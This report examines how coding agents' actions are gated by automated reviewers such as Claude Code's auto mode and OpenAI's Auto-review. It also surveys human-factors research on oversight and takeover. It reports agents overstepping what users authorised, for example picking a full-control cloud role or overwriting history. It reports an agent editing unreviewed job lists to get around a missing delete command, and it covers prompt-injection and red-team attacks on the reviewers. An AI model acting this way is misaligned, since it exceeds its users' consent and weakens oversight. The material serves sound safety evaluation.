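In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In *auto mode*, a second model called the classifier decides instead. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, gives a fixed order for handling each action:

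1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from some protected ones.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and web requests.

Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because a Python script can do almost anything and the classifier would never check it under such a rule.

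The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls* (the exact requests the agent makes to its tools), but not the agent's explanations or the text of the files and web pages it has read. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps instructions hidden in web pages from reaching the classifier. But if the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

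In the version the post describes, the classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier also has to work out what the user has consented to. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting a batch of branches (parallel copies of the code) from a shared server. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the request did not cover that much access.

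After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. Manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not go ahead.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even when the user asks for them (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Companies can add other actions to this group. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

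She can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to upload its changes. The classifier then blocks uploads until she lifts the ban. However, the ban can be lost, because the classifier rereads it from the conversation at every check and the software that shortens long conversations may drop her message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs certainty. Ordinary software applies that rule, so it still works after the conversation is shortened.

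### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without a network connection. It needs approval to do anything else. Auto-review sends these approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox's limits stay the same.

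Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of them. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

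| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the reviewer checks | Most commands, web requests and other actions that no rule or exemption settles | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | A shortened transcript that also includes the agent's visible messages and its tools' outputs |
| Effect of repeated blocks | After three in a row or 20 in a session, the user approves actions by hand | After three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's current turn ends |
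| How the user can overrule a block | Approve it from a list of recent blocks, or name the exact action in a message | Approve one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer may still deny |

The second row shows a disagreement about design. OpenAI's reviewer receives more context, but also more text that an attacker could have written. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and the tools' outputs as well, the classifier caught fewer *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised.

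### The experiment with 1,053 testers

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, it published an experiment comparing the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

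The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
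| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier both blocked 937 − 800 = 137 commands, and at least one of them blocked 937 + 6 = 943. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would again have had to review every prompt.

The gain is so small partly because testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked 13.6% of them, or about 16.

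Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic takes this as evidence of fatigue, which is plausible. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Assigning the timing at random would have ruled this out, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did so.

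Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking people less often might bring them back to that early performance, but rejecting only about 17% of dangerous commands is far too little protection.

With this many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The study's design is a larger source of uncertainty. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the machine. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the study would not allow real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better in the comparison. It doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the same sessions, so the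 89% and the 13.6% describe only half of each reviewer's performance.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. If the software flagged more trivial events in auto mode, that would also lower the mode's percentage without making it safer.

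### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players lose points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

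Anthropic describes the testers' commands as clearly dangerous, so they were not simply harder to judge than the game's. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands in the game, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. But players had been told to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw, while the testers had no warning and saw one threat.

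Suppose a reviewer catches two threats in three and wrongly blocks one safe command in five. Among 1,000 commands in the game, she would block about 227 of the 340 threats and 132 of the 660 safe commands, so nearly two-thirds of her blocks would be right. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, which is closer to ordinary work, she would block about 200 safe commands for every 1,000 she reviewed, or about 300 for each threat she caught. Few people would keep that up for long. They would start to approve almost everything, and almost all of those approvals would be correct.

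The stakes also differed. Players lost points for a wrong answer, and the game froze for a couple of seconds. Testers lost nothing by approving the planted command, and fell behind with the coding if they stopped to investigate. The players probably scored higher because they had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, many after seeing it on the technology forum Hacker News, and because anyone who played more than once could learn the answers.

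The two rates don't conflict, because the studies tested people under different conditions. The game comes closer to measuring how well people recognise danger when they are looking for it, while Anthropic's experiment comes closer to measuring what they notice when they are busy with something else, as an agent's supervisor usually is. Neither study tested developers running their own projects with their own data at risk, and the rate for them might fall anywhere between the two.

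The game also shows which threats people miss. Players let through 35.0% of commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as a file of cloud passwords, about three times the rate for obviously destructive commands. They did worst on commands whose names hide what they do, missing the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to run hostile code or send data out. One of the three was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents.

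The players had the information they needed, but many did not read it or did not connect it with the command. Showing a clerk the bill and the order along with the payment request may therefore not be enough. A prompt that stated the effect ("this script sends your project's data to an unknown server") would take less effort to understand than a log.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 45% of requests to clear a folder of build files that the software can recreate, and 59% of requests to download packages from the company's own server. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Some of the others caught every threat by blocking every command.

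### Tests by outside researchers

The closest independent comparison of people with an automated reviewer did not find a large advantage for the reviewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and personal files. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

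The group with rules did worst. Its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who judged each action, and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. The published counts imply that the rules group blocked about 40%, the automated reviewer about 54% and the people who judged each action about 60%. The last two rates are close enough that a larger study could easily reverse their order.

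People probably did better here than in Anthropic's experiment for the same reasons as in the game. Seven actions in 18 were excessive, so refusals were often right, and nobody had to answer 50 prompts. The participants had also practised on two examples from each category. The two studies also count different things as failures. A user may be happy with an agent doing more than she requested, and Yan separates what a user prefers from what the task authorised, but approving a command that destroys a project is much harder to defend.

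The rules failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action arrived, and then they tended to approve it. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but there was no reliable time saving once Yan counted the time spent writing them. "Ask" is a cautious setting only if whoever answers is willing to say no, but it looks cautious regardless, so operators who set an agent's permissions face the same temptation to choose it.

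Developers also report approving agents' actions inattentively. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the rest, so awareness of the risk does not seem to be enough to prevent it. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey cannot show what caused the habit.

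Automated reviewers can also approve unsafe actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope was not. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer cluster, where jobs with similar names belong to other people. The agent worked through 128 requests like this in isolated test environments and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 (81.0%) of the 142 that were unsafe.

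There were two causes. First, 51 of the 115 were edits to files in the working folder, which auto mode exempts because developers can normally reverse such edits. But in these tests, the folder held the lists that recorded the current jobs and stored files. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list instead, which had the same effect but was not reviewed. The agent wasn't trying to evade the classifier. Auto mode still exempts most edits in the working folder.

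Second, the classifier made many mistakes on the actions it did check. It allowed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Turning on auto mode only raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which makes the test much harder than ordinary work. A language model labeled each action as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched a human checker's on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The tests date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier and its rules. Even so, the kind of request they used is common, since people rarely list every item when they ask someone to tidy up.

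### Trying to get past the reviewers

In March, Anthropic had published a less favourable figure, based on 52 overeager actions that Claude Code had really attempted in the company's own work. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The classifier did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, missing 5.7%.

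Anthropic then had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, *red-team* the classifier, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On the withheld attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

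This is better evidence than most vendor tests because Anthropic had not seen the attacks and so could not tune the classifier to them. The rates come from Anthropic, but Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes only the methods and lessons. One lesson is that a monitor that steps in as soon as the agent writes risky code will block a lot of work that would never have hurt anyone. If it waits until the agent runs or publishes the code, it has fewer chances to stop the harm.

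Trębacz and colleagues measured Auto-review's *recall*, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer correctly denied. Recall was 90.3% on artificial examples of overeager behaviour and 99.3% on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers only three kinds of attack: running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering with data are included. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly let these through because it judged them not to be serious, and that its researchers often agreed. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox.

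These results all measure how many dangerous actions a reviewer allowed, but on very different cases:

| Dangerous actions tested | Reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, three kinds of attack | Auto-review | 0.7% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | Auto mode, March | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | Auto mode | 7% |
| Artificial overeager actions | Auto-review | 9.7% |
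| Prompt injection, all kinds of attack | Auto-review | 9.8% |
| Commands planted among the testers' prompts | Auto mode, August | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | Auto mode, March | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, including unreviewed edits | Auto mode, April | 81% |

The table doesn't show which of the two products is better, because no row has results for both. The results do suggest that reviewers are better at spotting theft than at telling whether a helpful-looking action exceeds the user's instructions. For example, an invoice agent's reviewer would probably stop the agent from emailing the supplier file to a stranger, but would find it harder to decide whether "clear the backlog" covers a disputed bill.

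Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test both products against the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result mainly shows that the Claude models themselves resisted these attacks, rather than that Anthropic's classifier is better. Even with no reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

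In the same test, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

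Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios and an attacker needs to find just one that works. Later the same month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode.

### The remaining 11%

Both companies say that their reviewers cannot guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's changes to important live systems. A 13.6% detection rate casts doubt on that advice, unless people who know that an action is important check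 much more carefully than the testers did. The game gives some reason to expect that they would, but nobody in these experiments reviewed a change to a live system.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on a software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

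An 11% miss rate adds up. If an agent attempts six dangerous commands over a few months and the classifier's misses are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 50%.

Repeated attempts at a single goal similarly raise the odds that a dangerous action gets through. Auto mode encourages a blocked agent to look for another route and calls in the user only after three blocks in a row. If all three routes were equally dangerous and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). The real figure should be lower, because the second route is usually safer than the first and a classifier that blocks one version of an action will probably block a similar one. The size of the reduction depends on the agent, since a hijacked agent would not be looking for a safer route.

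How often agents attempt something dangerous and how much damage one missed action can do therefore matter as much as the miss rate. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misused them. For the invoice agent, this means keeping the €500 limit in the payment tool even after the company adds an automated reviewer.

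## Experiments on changing the level of automation and taking over

An automated reviewer decides on one action at a time, but a manager who cuts an invoice agent's payment limit from €500 to €100 affects every later payment. The larger bills then go to a clerk who may not have paid one by hand for months. Researchers have studied such changes for decades, mostly with pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers. This section covers two of their questions, who should change the level of automation and whether a person can take over when it drops.

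### Who should change the level

In *adaptable automation*, the person changes the level of automation, while in *adaptive automation* the system changes it, for example when it detects that its operator has too much to do. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the term *flexible autonomy* for both.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, reviewed this research for the US nuclear regulator and found drawbacks to both manual and automatic changes of level. Changing the level manually takes effort, and operators most want help when they have the least effort to spare, so some never ask for it. Automatic changes take no effort but can disorient operators, who often fail to notice them. If a measurement hovers around the threshold, the system may also switch back and forth every few seconds. The Simplex architecture solves this problem with a dwell time.

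Bundling many settings into a single command can make changing the level of automation less laborious. *Playbook* interfaces do this with "plays", named routines that a person calls much as a sports team calls a play. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an interface by Calhoun and colleagues that let pilots of several drones move between four control modes, from manual flight to plays. The results were promising, but pilots wanted to combine modes within one task. An invoice company could define a "month end" play that raises the payment limit, still requires approval for first payments to new suppliers, and expires after three days.

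*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study, tested what difference it makes to ask pilots before changing the level of automation. Twenty-four army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer. They kept a drifting circle on a target, responded to warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, and balanced fuel between tanks. When the software calculated that a pilot's workload was leaving the comfortable range, it chose a job to automate or hand back. In the *voluntary* version it suggested the change and the pilot decided, while in the *forced* version it made the change without asking. The researchers also varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why, and every pilot worked under all four combinations.

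Pilots understood the situation much better across a change in automation level when they had agreed to it. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking jobs it had already taken over. The explanatory display raised workload and made pilots worse at handling several jobs at once, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The best combination was a sparse display with voluntary changes, and the worst was an explanatory display with forced ones.

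The finding about displays seems to contradict Bradshaw and colleagues' argument that people need to see what a machine is doing. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, also found that more information made people's use of automation more accurate, although letting them choose how much they saw was no better than a fixed setting. The pilots, however, had to read the explanations while doing up to four other things, whereas a clerk who has stopped to judge one payment has time to look at the bill. Vogl and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand or only in some phases of a flight, which would suit an operator watching several agents.

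Their experiment did not require the software to infer a pilot's workload from heartbeat or eye movements, which is one of the hardest parts of adaptive automation. The scenarios were scripted, so the software could calculate the workload at each moment from the tasks on the screen. The voluntary version was not fully adaptable, because the software still decided when to suggest a change. The results therefore support asking for consent, but provide less evidence about leaving the timing to the pilot.

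Requiring the operator's consent before increasing an AI agent's authority is easy, but waiting for consent before reducing it is riskier, because the agent keeps that authority while the operator decides.

### When the work comes back

Most adaptive systems in these experiments respond to the state of the person, but a rule such as TRAP responds to the state of the agent, so it may return work to someone who is already busy.

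*Adaptive automation*, a 2018 driving experiment, compared two systems that responded in opposite ways when a driver looked away from the road. In the "Backup" condition, the car took over the steering, while in the "Forced" condition, the car had been steering and made the driver take control. Drivers reported the lowest workload with Backup. Under Forced, they went abruptly from having little to do to having too much. The automated steering never failed in this experiment, which favoured Backup, since an unreliable system would be a poor substitute for even a distracted driver.

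An invoice agent that loses its authority at month end could put a clerk in the same position as the Forced drivers. Unlike a carmaker, though, a company can delay the work by having the harness hold the bills in a queue until the clerk is ready.

Evidence on whether adaptive automation makes work easier is mixed. *Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis of studies since 2000, found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. In an experiment in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), participants performed better but their average workload did not fall. They used the time they gained for tasks they had previously neglected. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes a system that deliberately raised the workload of people who had too little to do by giving a tracking task back to them. A manager who expects an agent to leave her clerks free and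 alert may find that they have filled the time with other work.

In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators decide when to raise the level of automation, and either they or the control system can lower it. According to O'Hara and Higgins, operators choose whether the system stays off, advises them or carries out routine operations. If the reactor shuts down suddenly or something else abnormal happens, the system returns to manual by itself. It can't change safety equipment at any level and has to prompt an operator to do it. This is close to the arrangement for the invoice agent, whose authority has a ceiling and can be cut quickly, but it depends on having trained staff in the control room at all hours.

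### Drone teams and language-model agents

In some recent experiments, a person directs a group of robots through a language model. The person states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and the person corrects or approves the plan.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) tested such a system on simulated drone searches. Missions took 463 seconds on average, 64.2% less than when operators coded the mission by hand, which implies about 1,290 seconds for hand coding. Hand coding is a slow baseline, and an experienced team with ordinary planning software might have come closer to the system's time. The more useful result is that the system produced a successful new plan in 97% of cases when operators flagged a problem, for instance by telling it to avoid the north-west quadrant after a weather alert.

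The effort of supervising such a system is uneven. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a robot swarm while researchers recorded signs of physical stress. Stress stayed fairly steady while tasks ran without help, but rose when a sequence of tasks failed and the volunteer had to go back to the model to fix the problem. An average workload score can hide these peaks, which occur when an operator would be deciding whether to cut the system's authority.

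Reviewing plans also takes time. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people approved every plan before robots carried it out. The time from request to first action averaged 198 seconds, compared with roughly 300 for manual planning. That delay is acceptable when planning a job, but it is far too long when an operator needs to stop one that has gone wrong.

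Giving a system more autonomy does not always reduce a person's influence. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), users could steer a simulated swarm only through one helper robot. They performed better and with less effort when they gave the helper high-level orders than when they controlled it manually. These orders may have been too coarse for unusual situations, such as the swarm breaking apart. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), participants supervising a team of software agents identified fewer targets when they worked manually than when the agents needed their consent to act or acted unless vetoed.

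Experiments with software agents built on language models have mostly compared settings that the researchers fixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), the researchers decided whether a user could edit the agent's plan, intervene in its execution, do both or do neither. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) studied an agent that wrote messages for its user and, depending on the condition, needed approval for all of them, none of them, or only those in which it detected sensitive information. These designs can show which setting people trust or work well with, but not how someone's understanding changes when the setting changes halfway through a task, which Vogl and colleagues measured in pilots.

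*HAS-Bench* (2026) compares several degrees of human participation in an agent's work, with a language model playing the human. Such a benchmark can test whether an agent makes good use of advice, but it is a poor guide to how a tired clerk would respond to an alarm after two quiet hours.

### Out of the loop

People who have been watching a machine do a job are often slower or less accurate when they suddenly have to do it themselves. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem* and attribute much of it to a loss of *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In a 1995 experiment, an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People with less situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness.

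In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance for each experiment. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 once it had failed and people had to do the job by hand. Human-factors researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

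The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them had measured performance after a failure, so the figure is uncertain. The results for awareness were also inconsistent. Awareness fell as automation increased in five of 11 experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four.

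*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the same line in a larger experiment, in which 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups it missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took longer to resolve the conflicts it missed.

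Students also caught fewer of these conflicts when they were more tired or busier than usual. They caught more when they trusted the automation more than usual, whereas in the group's previous study extra trust had made people slower. Because these findings are inconsistent, as Griffiths and colleagues accept, a company would be unwise to adjust an agent's authority based on how much its clerk says she trusts it.

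The invoice agent takes the equivalent step when it goes from matching a bill to an order to deciding whether to pay it. A clerk who makes that decision herself has to look at the bill. If she only watches payments go through, she may know little about any of them when something goes wrong. An experiment with pilots, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), is consistent with this. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but let them release the weapons than when the computer did everything.

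In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should draw their principles from studying complex settings directly. Their objection has some force here, because six failures in 30 is an extremely high rate for a working system, and the students knew their job was to catch them. A clerk whose agent makes one serious mistake a year would probably be less prepared to catch it, so the laboratory figures may understate the problem.

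### How long a takeover takes

The largest body of data on takeovers comes from studies of cars that steer themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time was measured from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

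| Difference between two conditions in the same study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| The driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| The driver has more time available | 1.35 s longer |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| The alert uses sound or vibration, not only a light or text | 1.41 s shorter |
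| The driver can see the takeover coming | 0.54 s shorter |

The rows for closed eyes, type of alert and anticipation rest on five or fewer studies each.

A slower takeover can be a better one, because drivers who get more warning take longer partly to check their mirrors first. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. A warning that comes five seconds earlier therefore adds 1 to 1.5 seconds to the takeover but still leaves the driver about 3.5 to 4 seconds more to deal with the hazard.

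The average takeover time is a bad basis for deciding how long to give drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that a substantial minority of drivers need much longer than the average. If nine people take three seconds and a tenth person takes 20, the average is 4.7 seconds, but a five-second allowance is 15 seconds too short for the tenth person. Takeover times vary even more when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in such cases.

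Too much time causes trouble as well, since drivers may treat an early alert as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the allowance to the driver and situation:

*time allowed* = *predicted takeover time* + *buffer*.

They have not yet shown that a car can predict the first term well enough.

### Cutting an agent's authority within seconds

A driver's takeover time begins with an alert or a hazard she can see. An operator may have neither, so the time before she notices anything belongs in the calculation too:

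*actions before the cut* = *actions per second* × (*time to notice* + *time to decide* + *time for the change to take effect*).

Suppose the invoice agent is paying a batch of forged bills, at €500 every two seconds. An operator who responded as fast as the average driver would stop it after one or two payments. If she needed another 12 seconds to work out what was wrong, six more payments would go out, worth €3,000. After 20 seconds the agent would reach its daily limit of €5,000, and the payment tool would stop it even if no one was watching. For an agent this fast, a limit set in advance protects the company better than an operator's reactions.

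An office worker supervising AI agents would probably do worse at taking over than the driving figures suggest. Drivers in a simulator are in their seats, facing the road, and they know how to drive. The office worker may be in another room or watching six agents, and has to work out from a log what has gone wrong. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that oversight tools generally assume a user has the time and motivation to inspect carefully. It also cites evidence that long accounts of a model's reasoning can make people perform worse and misjudge how well they are doing.

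In other respects the operator's task is easier than the driver's. A car on a motorway needs continuous steering, so somebody has to take over competently within seconds, whereas a payment can usually wait. To stop the agent, the operator needs to know only that something looks wrong. She needs to know more to choose which permission to cut, and much more to do the agent's work herself. A good control panel would let her stop the payments before deciding what else to do. Stopping an agent that balances an electricity grid or flies a drone may be as dangerous as letting it carry on, so the driving research applies much more directly to such agents.

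Software can also step in earlier than a person would. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models monitored a student's reasoning on 30 brain teasers and could step in with advice. People stepped in on 74% of the problems, on average about three-quarters of the way through. The models stepped in on 94%, about a quarter of the way through. On the six problems the student would have solved alone, the models interrupted 72% of the time and people 37%.

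A monitor that intervenes too readily is annoying in tutoring but could be useful for temporarily lowering the limit on an agent's authority. A needless reduction is easy to reverse, and a person can decide whether to restore the limit without having to act before the agent does. False alarms still have to be rare enough that the person keeps investigating alarms instead of just restoring the limit every time.

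Some of what helps drivers should help operators too. An alert that makes a sound is better than one that only changes colour on a screen. Rehearsal also helps and takes little effort. In the driving studies, a single earlier takeover saved about a second. A rehearsal could save an operator far more time by revealing that she doesn't know where the stop button is or lacks permission to use it.

### Losing the skill to take over

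Practicing how to stop an agent does not preserve the skill needed to do its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an *irony of automation*. The more a machine does, the less practice people get, yet they are still expected to take over when the machine cannot cope, which tends to be when the job is hardest.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents create the same problem for the people who oversee them. It cites developers who become so distant from the code they review that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. It also warns that people who start using an agent before they have learned the job may never acquire the knowledge that oversight requires. This is a position paper, so its evidence is selected to support a case. Much of that evidence concerns people who use AI to write or think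 for them, and nobody has yet followed the overseers of agents for years to measure how fast their skills fade.

They recommend that companies rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. At the invoice company, a clerk could process one bill in 20 entirely by herself, seeing the agent's answer only after she has finished. This would give her practice at spotting doubtful bills, keep her familiar with the suppliers and give the company an independent check on the agent. But doing 5% of the work by hand takes time, and a company that bought the agent to save that time will be tempted to cut the manual work.

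## How people use these controls in daily work

Records of ordinary use cover people working on their own projects, with their own files at risk. They rarely show whether a particular approval was a mistake, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the task and knows which actions are dangerous. Most of the detailed records concern coding agents, and much of the data comes from the companies that sell those agents.

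### Approving in advance, interrupting later

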